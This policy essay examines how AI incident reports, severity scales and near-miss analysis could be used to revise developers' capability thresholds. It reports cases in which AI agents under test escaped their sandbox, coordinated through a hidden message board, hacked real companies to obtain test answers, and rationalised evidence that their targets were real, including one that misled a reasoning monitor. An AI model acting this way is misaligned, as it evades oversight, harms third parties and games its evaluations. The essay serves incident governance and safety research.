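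The experts put the chance of catastrophic harm at 10% or more for 18 of the 24 risks if companies and governments carried on as they were. The highest estimates were 21.5% for AI with dangerous capabilities and 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks. The experts lowered both estimates to 12% for a scenario in which companies and governments took practical, cost-effective measures, but five risks stayed above 10% and all 24 stayed above 5%.

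These figures cover Level 5 harm in any category, so an expert could have had $100 billion in losses in mind rather than a million deaths. That sum is less than a thousandth of the world's yearly output. The question covered harm from each risk over five years and was not limited to a single event. If AI added $20 billion a year to the cost of cybercrime, the total would reach $100 billion in five years even if no attack made the news. Anterola and colleagues' yearly estimate for unrestricted access to a single model is more than three times that $20 billion.

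Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may have focused on money because it is easy to quantify. They also suggest that "authoritarian lock-in", a Level 5 harm to democratic norms, might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to 1 million. They describe the percentages as a summary of beliefs, not as frequencies. None of the percentages could serve as the baseline in a calculation like the ones for cyberattacks and epidemics, because nobody can tell which harm they refer to. The study is better suited to choosing which risks to examine first, although the five risks with the highest average severity are practically tied, with scores between 3.44 and 3.49.

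### Grading weakened defences

The tracker's levels describe harm that has happened. Nuclear regulators also grade events that hurt nobody, using the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale, which two international agencies introduced in 1990. Each of its seven levels is roughly ten times as severe as the one below. Levels 1 to 3 are incidents and Levels 4 to 7 are accidents. Chernobyl and Fukushima are the only events at Level 7.

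Officials rate a nuclear event on its effects on people and the environment, on damage and radiation inside the plant, and on how far it weakened the plant's defences. The event's level is the highest of these ratings. A plant has several layers of protection, known as "defence in depth", so that no single failure causes an accident. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) reproduces a standard list of these layers, which begins with careful design to prevent failures, followed by control and surveillance systems to catch any that occur. To rate a weakened defence, officials ask how bad the accident could have been and how many layers were left. A 1989 fire at the Vandellòs plant in Spain released no radiation but received Level 3 because it knocked out several safety systems.

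An incident that only weakened defences can be graded no higher than Level 3, so a near miss never outranks a serious accident. An earlier severity scale in the AI Incident Database had no such limit. Its "Severe" level covered incidents in which a small number of people "were or were almost gravely injured or killed", so the count of six incidents at that level doesn't separate deaths from near misses.

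A case from July 2026 shows how a separate rating for defences could help AI regulators. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, with their safety filters switched off, in an environment whose only connection to the internet was a service for fetching software. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the models exploited an unknown flaw in that service and moved through OpenAI's research network until they reached a machine with internet access. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI tools, apparently because they had reasoned that it might have the answers to the test. Hugging Face recorded more than 17,000 automated actions and stopped the intrusion by itself, days before OpenAI traced it to its own test.

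On the tracker's scale, this incident would probably be Level 1 or 2, unless the models turned out to have taken a lot of personal data. On a scale like the nuclear one, it would deserve the top grade for a near miss, because only the victim's own defences were left. OpenAI had deliberately turned off one layer of protection, the isolated environment had failed, and OpenAI's monitoring had not connected the attack to the test in time.

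Counting safety layers is harder for an AI system than for a reactor. Engineers design a plant's layers to fail independently, and regulators know what they are. An AI developer's refusals, filters and monitors often depend on similar models, so one trick may defeat several of them. No two companies have the same set of layers, either. A regulator would need each developer to list its layers in advance, because otherwise the developer could decide after an incident how many had worked.

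### Ten incidents and eight criteria

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, wrote a procedure for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response and tried it on ten cases. An assessor works through eight criteria in order:

1. **Cause.** Did AI help cause the incident, and how sure is the assessor?
2. **Scope.** Do existing rules exclude it, as they often do for military uses?
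3. **Immediate triggers.** Did a model help with a CBRN weapon, did someone take a model's weights, or did the developer lose control?
4. **Pattern.** Does the incident share a root cause with others? If so, the assessor treats them as one.
5. **Severity.** Has harm in a recognised category reached Level 4?
6. **Spread.** Does containing the incident require several countries to cooperate?
7. **Irreversibility.** Has permanent damage in one country affected others?
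8. **Near miss.** Did it reveal a weakness that other systems or countries share?

The result is to escalate the incident, to send an alert or to discard it.

| Incident | Result |
|---|---|
| Chinese-linked espionage using Claude | Escalate |
| Sexual deepfakes made with the chatbot Grok | Escalate |
| Psychological harm to chatbot users | Escalate |
| Influence campaigns funded by Russian military intelligence | Escalate |
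| Russian-linked websites that planted propaganda in AI training data | Escalate |
| Exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents | Alert |
| Coding agent that publicly attacked a programmer who had rejected its work | Alert |
| Alleged ricin plot in India | Discard |
| Military use of AI to choose targets | Discard |
| School shooting by a user whose violent chats OpenAI allegedly didn't report | Discard |

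The procedure worked best for sudden, severe events with a clear AI cause, such as the espionage, and less well for the deepfakes and psychological harm. Grok users made about 6,700 non-consensual sexual images an hour at the peak, some of children. OpenAI has reported that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, or roughly 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Neither case reached Level 4 in any single category, even though regulators had treated the harm as severe.

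Both cases scored Level 3 in several categories, and the procedure had no rule for combining the scores. None of the scale's descriptions fitted the main harms, which were distress, emotional dependence and loss of dignity. Gomez and colleagues nevertheless report that both cases passed the severity criterion once they had grouped the events. That result is hard to reconcile with the written levels, unless the assessors judged the groups by overall impression. The decision to escalate seems right, but another team using the same descriptions could have reached the opposite one.

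The tracker's new categories for psychological harm and child sexual exploitation should partly close this gap, but they don't help grade an incident that scores Level 3 in several categories. Counting three or more Level 3 scores as a Level 4 would be simple, but it would also raise the grade of incidents where the same harm is scored in several categories. For example, a deepfake can count as malicious content, a privacy breach and a violation of rights.

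Incidents should stay on the record even when nobody needs to respond to them, because some of the discarded cases would still matter to someone revising a capability threshold. Investigators had not confirmed that AI played a part in the ricin plot, and the accused already knew some toxicology, so there was little reason to call an international meeting. But a regulator checking a biological threshold would want to know what the accused had asked a chatbot, if they had used one, and whether the answers had helped.

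### Grouping, early triggers and tolerances

Gomez and colleagues propose grouping incidents that share a root cause and occur within a set period. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act already requires banks and other financial firms to do this when their computer systems fail. On the tracker's scale, a single $50,000 fraud is Level 2, but 2,000 of them graded as a group are Level 4.

The grade then depends on what counts as a shared cause. The group may stay small if the cause is one criminal gang using one model, but if it is "language models can write convincing messages", nearly all AI fraud belongs together and the group is certain to reach Level 4. Gomez and colleagues allow grouping by technical cause, shared capability or shared context, each with its own time limit. Grouping by capability is the natural choice for testing a capability threshold, as long as the regulator records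 the number of events next to the total, so that 2,000 small frauds don't look like one large theft.

The second remedy is to report some events before anyone has confirmed harm, as governments must for a single case of smallpox. A developer may see a user get help with a weapon, or find that someone has copied a model's weights, but can't see what happens next. The police or a hospital may see the harm without knowing that a model was involved. Early reporting suits dangers that are severe and irreversible and leave little time to act. If it covered much more than these, officials would have to sort through thousands of reports of ordinary misuse.

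Neither remedy works for continuous harm. Chatbots affect vulnerable users in many countries every week, so a rule based on severity and spread would be triggered either constantly or never. Gomez and colleagues suggest setting a tolerance instead, as banks do for fraud losses, and reporting when the rate rises above it. Suppose a regulator set the tolerance for OpenAI's measure at 0.08% of weekly users. The current figure of 0.07% would not trigger a report, but an increase of about 70,000 people a week would.

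Chance alone would almost never cause a false alarm at this scale, because a count of 500,000 normally varies by only about 700. A change in how OpenAI identifies users at risk could easily cause one. Gomez and colleagues therefore want companies to agree on definitions before anyone sets tolerances. Anthropic's measure, "disempowerment potential", for example, overlaps with OpenAI's but isn't the same. Tolerances based on the current rate also treat today's harm as normal. A company whose product was already harmful when monitoring began would have the easiest target to meet, so a regulator should add an absolute limit for all companies.

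### What developers have to report

Few of these ideas are in law. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, compare the definitions that trigger a report in California and the EU. SB 53 has four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- unauthorised access to, changes to or removal of a frontier model's weights that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
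- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deception against its developer to escape controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour.

Developers have 15 days to report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition.

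The EU AI Act defines a "serious incident" as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. For high-risk AI systems, the reporting deadline is 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death and 15 days for the rest. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents without undue delay.

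The next table applies both definitions to five hypothetical events. The answers are inferences from the wording, not legal rulings.

| Event | SB 53 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| A thief copies a model's weights, with no known victims | No | Probably not |
| A model helps a user make a pathogen, but police step in first | No | No |
| A model escapes its developer's control and hurts nobody | Only if it deceived the developer and materially raised catastrophic risk | Probably not |
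| A chatbot malfunctions and a user dies | Only if it counts as loss of control | Yes |
| Users make thousands of sexual deepfakes | No | Possibly, as a breach of fundamental rights |

The EU definition covers a much wider range of ordinary harm, but only California's has a reporting trigger that clearly applies even when no one is harmed. Both leave out the events from which a regulator would learn most about dangerous capabilities, such as the theft of model weights or a foiled attempt to make a pathogen. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI partly fills this gap, because its signatories also agree to report serious cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of weights.

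The breach of Hugging Face fell outside California's law, most clearly because the clause on loss of control requires a death or injury, and nobody was hurt. KQED says that the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running, but the exclusion applies only to the clause on deception, and only to evaluations designed to elicit deception, whereas OpenAI was testing hacking. OpenAI told Bloomberg that it had been in contact with law enforcement and other authorities about the incident, but the law did not require it to report the breach.

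Outsiders may learn little even about the incidents that developers report. The text of SB 53, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, exempts the reports from public records requests, but the Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised summary each year from January 2027. A report must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved internal use of the model, but it does not have to include a severity grade. The state could add a grade without changing which incidents must be reported.

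Large developers must also send the state summaries of how they assess catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page also invites the public to report incidents. These channels might reveal some near misses, but a company's summary of its own assessment is a poor substitute for a report of what went wrong.

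### Whether two graders agree

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a small trial in which the tracker's team tested its grades. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research read the reports on 10 incidents and independently rated each one in all ten categories. Their severity ratings had a weighted kappa of 0.31, which is conventionally considered only "fair" agreement. A weighted kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

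Kappa can be low even when two reviewers give the same answer most of the time, because most incidents do no harm in most categories. If two reviewers each rated 90 of 100 items as negligible and agreed on 88, their unweighted kappa would be about 0.33. They would agree on only 4 of the 16 items that at least one of them rated above negligible, which are the items a regulator cares about.

Several language models agreed with the reviewers' final joint ratings at least as well as the reviewers had agreed with each other. This is a weak test, partly because discussion removes some mistakes and makes a joint rating easier to match than one person's first opinion. The models do have the advantage of consistency. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the same answer 94% of the time across all the tracker's classifications, but a model can be consistently wrong. Mylius estimated from spot checks in 2025 that about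 20% of incidents had a severity rating one or two levels away from a person's.

Graders seem to agree less on what could have happened than on what did. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) analysed 1,331 incidents involving children and had more than one person code a sample of 150. Agreement was 0.73 on the type of harm, 0.67 on what had failed, and 0.58 on whether to flag a plausible worst case. The agreement statistics aren't exactly the same, so the gap is only suggestive. Still, near-miss ratings depend on judgements about what could have happened, so they will probably need more graders than ratings of actual harm.

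Even a careful analyst can also use a grade meant for a different kind of harm. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) found that 96% of self-driving car incidents were rated negligible or minor, and that no known fatal crash was rated severe. The ratings apparently came from a column for national security impact. In the physical harm column, a crash with one death would have been Level 3.

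### Doubtful causes and missing reports

An incident is evidence about a model only if the model contributed to it. The usual test is whether the harm would have happened without AI. For psychological harm and deepfakes, Gomez and colleagues found that nobody could answer that question about a single conversation or image. The AI Incident Database avoids the problem by accepting "alleged" harm. Sidhu and colleagues describe a better approach, taken from a taxonomy of technical failures, that marks each cause as known or potential. A regulator could then count incidents twice, once using only known causes and once including potential ones, and check whether a trend appears in both counts.

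The counts come largely from the press. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) cites the Stanford AI Index, which recorded 149 incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025, and calls these figures severe underestimates because companies have commercial reasons to stay silent. The increase could reflect more harm, more users or more journalists interested in AI. Reporters also favour visible harm. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, systems that generate video, voice or images now account for around half of reported incidents, but this share is weak evidence of how often AI is used to steal from companies that prefer not to disclose the theft.

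Company logs would fill only some of the gaps. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents. Gomez and Machado (2026) point out in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* that some state influence campaigns left no trace in any developer's systems, and that only intelligence agencies and journalists detected them. A regulator therefore needs reports from victims and security agencies as well as developers.

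Because the sources are so uneven, a single number per incident would hide too much, so the table below separates the harm done, the harm that could have followed, and the evidence about AI's role. The levels are rough estimates on the tracker's scale, except Moltbook's, which come from Gomez and colleagues. Security researchers got into Moltbook's database in under three minutes and found about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens.

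| Incident | Harm done | Plausible worst case | Evidence of AI's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of Hugging Face | 1 or 2 | 3 or 4 | Strong, since OpenAI traced the attack to its models |
| Exposed Moltbook database | 2 or 3 | 4 or 5 | The platform served AI agents, but people found the flaw |
| Alleged ricin plot | 1 | 3 | Unconfirmed |

Moltbook ranks first by harm done, but a regulator reviewing a threshold for cyberattacks would learn much more from the Hugging Face breach, where the models found and used the flaws themselves. At least two people outside the developer should fill in each row independently, and the regulator should publish all their answers when they differ by more than one level.

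## Revising a threshold after an incident

An incident can show that a developer underestimated a risk without showing which part of the estimate was wrong. The worked example for cyberattacks multiplied four numbers to reach the regulator's limit of 0.02 extra billion-dollar losses a year: 200 attempts, the 5% that safeguards miss, a 10% chance of taking control of a company's network (the capability threshold), and the 1 in 50 takeovers that costs $1 billion. An incident can change any of these numbers or expose a path to harm that the calculation left out.

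| What the incident shows | Effect on the 10% threshold | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers make 400 attempts a year, not 200 | Falls to 5% | Lower the threshold or restrict access |
| The model takes control in 20% of real attempts, but managed only 8% in tests | None, but the model is past it | Correct the test and retest other models |
| 1 takeover in 25 costs $1 billion, not 1 in 50 | Falls to 5% | Lower the threshold |
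| Safeguards miss 10% of attempts, not 5% | Falls to 5% until someone repairs them | Repair the safeguards |
| A model attacks a company with no criminal involved | The threshold doesn't cover it | Write a new threshold |

A developer that picks the wrong response to an incident can spend a lot of money without reducing the risk. Lowering the threshold does nothing if the model was already past it and got around its filters. When a test understated what a model could do, better filters may contain that model, but the next one will go through the same faulty test.

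One breach is rarely enough to determine whether the estimated number of attempts or the estimated chance of success was wrong. Ten attempts with a 1 in 10 chance of success and 1,000 attempts with a 1 in 1,000 chance both produce one breach on average. Distinguishing the two requires a record of failed attempts. Victims seldom notice failed attempts, so the developer's own logs matter most.

### How far one event should move an estimate

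Analysts who estimate the rate of rare events often describe their starting beliefs with a gamma distribution, which has two settings, a shape and a number of years. The estimate carries about as much weight as if someone had watched for that many years and counted that many events. To update it, the analyst adds the new events to the shape and the new period to the years:

mean rate = (shape + events) ÷ (years + years observed)

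The table applies this to two starting estimates with the same mean, one event every ten years.

| Starting estimate | Mean at the start | After a year with one event | After a quiet year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape 0.5, 5 years | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.083 |
| Shape 5, 50 years | 0.1 | 0.118 | 0.098 |

The same event raises the weaker estimate by 150% but the stronger one by only 18%. Both means would return to 0.1 after nine more years without an event, because both estimates started at a rate of one event in ten years.

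Choosing between the two starting estimates requires judging how much past evidence still applies. Fifty years of records on attackers without AI might be worth only five years of evidence about attackers with this year's models, and dividing both settings of the stronger estimate by ten gives the weaker one. A regulator should fix that discount before an incident occurs. Otherwise a developer could wait for an incident and then choose the starting estimate that it changes least.

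Missed events make a quiet year less informative. If investigators detect half of all events, a year of watching counts as only half a year. Starting from the weaker estimate, one detected event then raises the mean to 0.27, and a quiet year lowers it only to 0.091. If investigators later began detecting every event, their count would double even if the danger had not changed.

If events occur at a true rate of *r* a year, the chance of seeing none in *n* years is e^(−*rn*), which falls to 5% when *rn* is about 3. This gives the rule that *n* years without an event put the 95% upper limit on the rate at about 3/*n*. Five years without an observed event therefore put the limit at 0.6 events a year, or 1.2 if half of all events go undetected. Ruling out the extra 0.02 events a year in the worked example would take 150 years without an event, even if investigators could always tell which attacks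 had involved AI.

### Near misses as fractions of an accident

Nuclear regulators also have too few accidents to learn from. In 1979 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set up its Accident Sequence Precursor programme, after reviewers of its WASH-1400 study recommended analysing the minor failures that could lead to major ones. After an event at a plant, analysts enter whatever failed or was out of service into a computer model of that plant. They leave everything else at its usual reliability and calculate the probability that the reactor core would have been damaged. The event is a precursor if that probability is at least 1 in a million, and a significant precursor if it is at least 1 in 1,000.

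In 2002, for example, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. No radiation escaped, so a count of accidents would not have included it, but the commission estimated the probability of core damage at about 6 in 1,000.

Analysts could do the same for the breach of Hugging Face, with much rougher numbers. Suppose there was a 5% chance that the models would have gone on to do something destructive, such as tampering with files that many companies download, a 20% chance that Hugging Face would then have failed to stop them in time, and a 10% chance that the damage would have reached $1 billion. Multiplying these invented figures gives a 1 in 1,000 chance of damage on that scale. If each figure could be off by a factor of three in either direction, the true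 chance could be anywhere from about 1 in 27,000 to 1 in 37.

These probabilities can be entered as fractions of an event in the formula for updating a rate. Twenty near misses with a 1% chance each add up to 0.2 of an event. Starting from the weaker estimate, a year with those near misses but no accidents would raise the mean from 0.1 to about 0.117, while a year with neither would lower it to 0.083. This is an approximation, but it uses evidence that counting only accidents would leave out.

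The comparison with reactors is limited because analysts can only assign a probability to a sequence of events that their risk model includes. Engineers know how a reactor's pumps and valves connect, but few people drawing up a risk model for AI in early 2026 would have included a group of AI agents turning a software service into a message board, which is how the Hugging Face breach began.

### What happened in the tests of 2026

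OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the July breach back to May. On May 12, an agent in a training run left a note for other agents in the service that OpenAI's isolated test environments used to fetch software. Two weeks later, another agent used the same service to reach the internet. An internal team noticed both activities in late May, but the people who handled an outage of the service in early July did not understand their significance. Their repairs accidentally wiped the agents' message board, and OpenAI restarted the tests.

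By July 8 the agents had rebuilt the board and regained internet access. They then ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and also read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

Impossible tasks seem to have caused much of this. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from those 198. Many agents kept attacking Hugging Face after they had the answer they needed, because they wrongly believed the grader would also check how they had found it.

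The breach affected several parts of a risk estimate. It showed that testing can lead to attempted attacks even when no criminal is involved. It was also evidence about success rates, since OpenAI (2026) concluded that capabilities seen in earlier evaluations "do apply in real-world settings". It showed, too, that the safeguards were incomplete, because OpenAI had not applied its monitoring of the models' written reasoning to these tests. OpenAI later found that this monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models got into Hugging Face.

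OpenAI's disclosure on July 21 prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic began on July 23 and had found three incidents by July 24, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In each, a test partner's environment had an unintended internet connection, although the prompt stated that there was none.

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data.
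- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded within about an hour. It then used credentials stolen from one of them, which belonged to a security company.
- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company, but stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

The search covered 141,006 test runs, and the three incidents involved six of them, or about 1 in 23,500. At that rate, a developer that does hundreds of thousands of runs a year should expect several break-ins. The search had missed some runs with internet access, and in August Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. A wider search of roughly 481 million transcripts found nothing else as severe.

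Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had apparently believed they were in a simulation. In September it concluded that two kinds of misalignment had contributed: the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and they had pursued their tasks recklessly. When researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model mostly continued, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

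This revision affects the choice of response. Closing the connection would be enough if a misconfigured network explained everything, but other safeguards may also fail if the model also tends to explain away signs that it is doing harm. One of Anthropic's newer monitors, which reads a model's reasoning after a run, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated.

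On August 4, the UK AI Security Institute reported a separate case in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test that deliberately gave it internet access. Axios reported that Meta's models had also hacked real systems before release. The Indian Express reported a similar case involving Google in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026).

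How many events to count is a matter of judgement. A regulator that had expected one such break-in every ten years at a developer, and held the weaker starting estimate, would raise its estimated rate to 0.25 a year if it counted Anthropic's four incidents as one event, and to 0.75 if it counted them separately. The same partner built the environments in all four incidents, which is a reason to count one event when estimating how often environments fail, but four different models attacked real systems, which is a reason to count four when estimating how models behave once an environment has failed.

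### What the developers changed

OpenAI and Anthropic both changed their safeguards and test procedures, but neither has announced a change to a capability threshold because of the incidents.

| Developer | Safeguards | Test procedures | Capability thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Stronger isolation and wider monitoring | Paused many runs and wrote clearer rules on who can stop or restart one | No published change, but a rewrite of the framework is under way |
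| Anthropic | A classifier that blocks attempts to escape a test environment as they happen | Paused cyber tests, set rules for outside testers and added tests for the behaviour it had missed | No announced change |

For two weeks, OpenAI also stopped one kind of training on the models it planned to release, and its largest planned run was still on hold in late August. OpenAI estimated that the new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. The monitoring pages staff about the most serious alerts, and staff are expected to pause the flagged activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

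In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described protections for each stage from training to release. They include an automatic stop if monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet, and a way to halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

Anthropic's new rules for outside testers, set out in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), address several of the causes. Testers should confirm that every task has a solution and, before the real test begins, have the model try to escape the test environment under supervision. In their prompts, they should tell the model not to use the internet instead of claiming that it has no access.

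OpenAI designated its Astra model Critical in September based on evaluations of Astra, not on the breach, in which a different, internal model did most of the damage. Astra was the first model to be designated Critical, so OpenAI had evidently not put that internal model in the same class. Yet the agents' actions came close to meeting the part of the Critical threshold that covers new kinds of attack on hardened targets. OpenAI could answer that the agents worked as a group with an unusual amount of computing power, or that Hugging Face was not hardened enough to count. Either way, a breach like this one should lead to a written decision on whether the model had crossed the threshold.

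OpenAI in effect created a new capability threshold without calling it one. It now requires monitoring for all training and tests that involve tools if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the breach. For Astra, the requirement also covers all other use with tools. This is a sensible response to a path that the old thresholds left out, but OpenAI announced it in a blog post, which is easier to change quietly than a framework with a changelog. The rewritten Preparedness Framework may include the requirement, but OpenAI does not appear to have published a replacement for the April 2025 version by early December 2026.

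Anthropic had no cyber threshold to revise. The current version of its policy took effect three weeks before the company disclosed the incidents. It has thresholds for two kinds of chemical and biological weapons, for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and for automated research. The misalignment threshold comes closest to covering the incidents, but it concerns sabotage that raises the odds of a later global catastrophe, and the theft of a database is far less severe.

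Changing safeguards first was right, because the immediate causes were open connections, missing monitors and models that didn't stop. But the incidents also showed that a model can be dangerous while it is still being tested for dangerous capabilities. Frameworks therefore need a testing threshold, set well below the release threshold, at which a developer must isolate and monitor a model before measuring its capabilities.

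### What the frameworks allow

All three developers' frameworks let new evidence affect their decisions, but none requires a developer to reconsider a capability threshold after an incident of a given size.

The most explicit clause lets Google consider the "historical incidence and severity of related events". Safeguards have to be stronger if the data suggest that people are likely to attempt misuse, and "would not have to be so strong" if the data suggest the opposite. The clause affects safeguards rather than thresholds. For misuse, Google requires a judgement on the remaining risk only for external releases, so a break-in during an internal test might not count until the company next wanted to release something.

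Google can change the thresholds in its regular review of the framework. Its examples of evidence for that review include research, evaluation results and information shared within the industry. They don't list incidents separately, but the shared information could presumably include an incident at another company.

The *Frontier Governance Framework* mentions incidents more often. OpenAI lists investigations of serious incidents among its sources for assessing risk, and cites a serious incident as one example of a reason to update a model's risk report. It also considers "other incidents affecting the industry" in its yearly assessment of the framework. These clauses ensure that someone reviews the evidence, but they don't specify what should change as a result.

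Anthropic's policy does not make an incident a reason to review a threshold, though Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months and reviews some past decisions in light of new information. The policy's changelog shows that Anthropic has relaxed one threshold and added another. In 2024 it downgraded the threshold for models that can copy themselves and survive on their own. Reaching that threshold would no longer automatically require stronger safeguards, but Anthropic would evaluate the model further and prepare those safeguards faster. In 2025 it added a threshold for helping state weapons programmes. Anthropic explained these changes by citing better analysis and practical experience with testing, and cited no incidents.

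OpenAI may soon go further. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, the kind of run OpenAI had paused. The paper's guidelines for that documentation cover investigations of misalignment incidents. Under such a rule, a run could not continue after an incident until someone had explained what went wrong.

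### Rules to set before the next incident

A company that decides after an incident what the incident means will be tempted to choose the cheapest explanation. Rules written beforehand make that harder. A regulator could require a review whenever:

- an event reaches the harm level and a model contributed to it
- the near misses of the past 12 months add up to more than a tenth of an event
- a safeguard fails that the risk estimate relied on, even if the failure does no harm
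- smaller incidents pass a number fixed in advance
- another developer reports an incident that the company's own models might repeat.

If a developer expects two smaller incidents a year, chance alone will produce five or more in about 5% of years, so five is a reasonable trigger. But if the true rate doubled to four a year, the count would reach five in only about 37% of years. A regulator that wanted faster warning could pool several developers' incidents or count incidents at a lower harm level, which are more frequent.

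Anthropic's experience supports the trigger for other developers' incidents. Its models had attacked real systems by April, but it found out only after OpenAI's disclosure led it to look. The failed-safeguard trigger would have applied at OpenAI in late May, when its staff saw agents reach the internet from an environment meant to prevent that. Reviewers would then have had more than six weeks before the agents started attacking Hugging Face. They might still have missed the danger, but the people who restarted the tests in July would at least have known about the message board.

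The power to stop a run should be separate from the power to revise a threshold. Stopping has to be quick, so the engineers on call should be able to do it without asking the team whose work they are interrupting. OpenAI's 30-minute rule rightly defaults to a pause when there is uncertainty. Someone outside the interrupted team should approve the restart.

Revising a threshold can take longer and needs to involve people with less at stake. At OpenAI, the legal department oversees changes to the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and board committees see the important ones. Anthropic's chief executive and its responsible scaling officer propose changes to its policy, and its board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Neither process requires agreement from anyone outside the company's own governance, but both companies brought in outside investigators in 2026. METR, an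 independent evaluator, and Redwood Research investigated the behaviour of the OpenAI models, and Anthropic agreed to give METR access to its transcripts and staff for at least eight weeks. A regulator could require such an investigation after the most serious events and require the company to respond publicly to the findings.

The review also needs two deadlines. Within a few days, the developer should tighten whatever could plausibly have failed, without waiting to learn the cause. Within about three months, it should decide whether to change the threshold permanently. If Anthropic had made its permanent decision in July, it would have relied on an explanation that it largely withdrew in September.

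### Whether thresholds should only tighten

OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* (October 2026) calls for "learning from experience, and strengthening rules as capabilities evolve", but doesn't mention relaxing rules. A regulator could adopt a formal rule that it may tighten a threshold after an incident but may never loosen one because a period has passed without incidents.

The best argument for such a rule is that quiet periods contain so little information. In June 2026, Anthropic's public record showed no break-ins during tests, though at least two had already happened. A quiet year may also result from the safeguards, which would make it a poor reason to remove them. Companies have a commercial interest in looser thresholds, and without the rule they could ask for them after every uneventful month. If they wrongly loosen a threshold, other people may be harmed, whereas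 an unnecessarily strict one mostly burdens the developer and its customers.

But if a threshold can only be tightened, later evidence can't undo a tightening caused by a false alarm. If chance alone sets off the trigger in about 5% of years, the probability of at least one false alarm in ten years is roughly 42%. Strict thresholds also do harm. They may block a hospital's security team from getting help with finding flaws because a criminal would want the same help, and money spent on monitoring a harmless model is not available for monitoring a dangerous one. Defences also improve. Once a country has stockpiled a vaccine against a pathogen, a model that helps people make that pathogen adds less expected harm than before.

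A rule that allows only tightening would also lead developers to set thresholds as loosely as possible at the start, or to word them so vaguely that nobody could tell when a model had crossed one. Developers would also have a stronger reason to keep quiet about near misses, since each report might lead to a permanently tighter threshold. This is the most serious objection, because regulators depend on those reports.

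The better rule is to allow loosening but require different evidence for it than for tightening. A plausible suspicion should be enough to tighten a threshold for a few months. The tightening should expire unless a review confirms it, so that a false alarm doesn't change the threshold permanently. Loosening should require positive evidence that the original estimate was too high, such as a large laboratory trial that finds little uplift or a demonstration that new safeguards hold against skilled attackers. An outside reviewer should have to agree, and the developer should publish its reasons before the change takes effect.

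Under this rule, years without a catastrophe would not justify loosening a threshold, but a fall in common incidents could support it. If a regulator expected 20 smaller incidents in a year and recorded only 8, the chance of a count that low would be about 1 in 500 if the underlying rate had not changed. Before accepting the fall as real, the reviewer would have to check that developers were searching their logs as thoroughly as before and that victims hadn't stopped reporting.

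## Where observed harm stops being a guide to capability

Revising a threshold after incidents only makes sense if recorded harm rises and falls with what AI models can do. In 2026 it often did not. Models became able to break into well-defended networks before anyone recorded comparable damage, while real attackers mostly used AI to exploit weaknesses that security teams had known about for years.

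### Ability without harm

A model can't do damage until it acts against a real target, either because someone directs it to or because its developer loses control of it. Developers test their models before release, so a good evaluation should find a dangerous ability before the model has caused any recorded harm.

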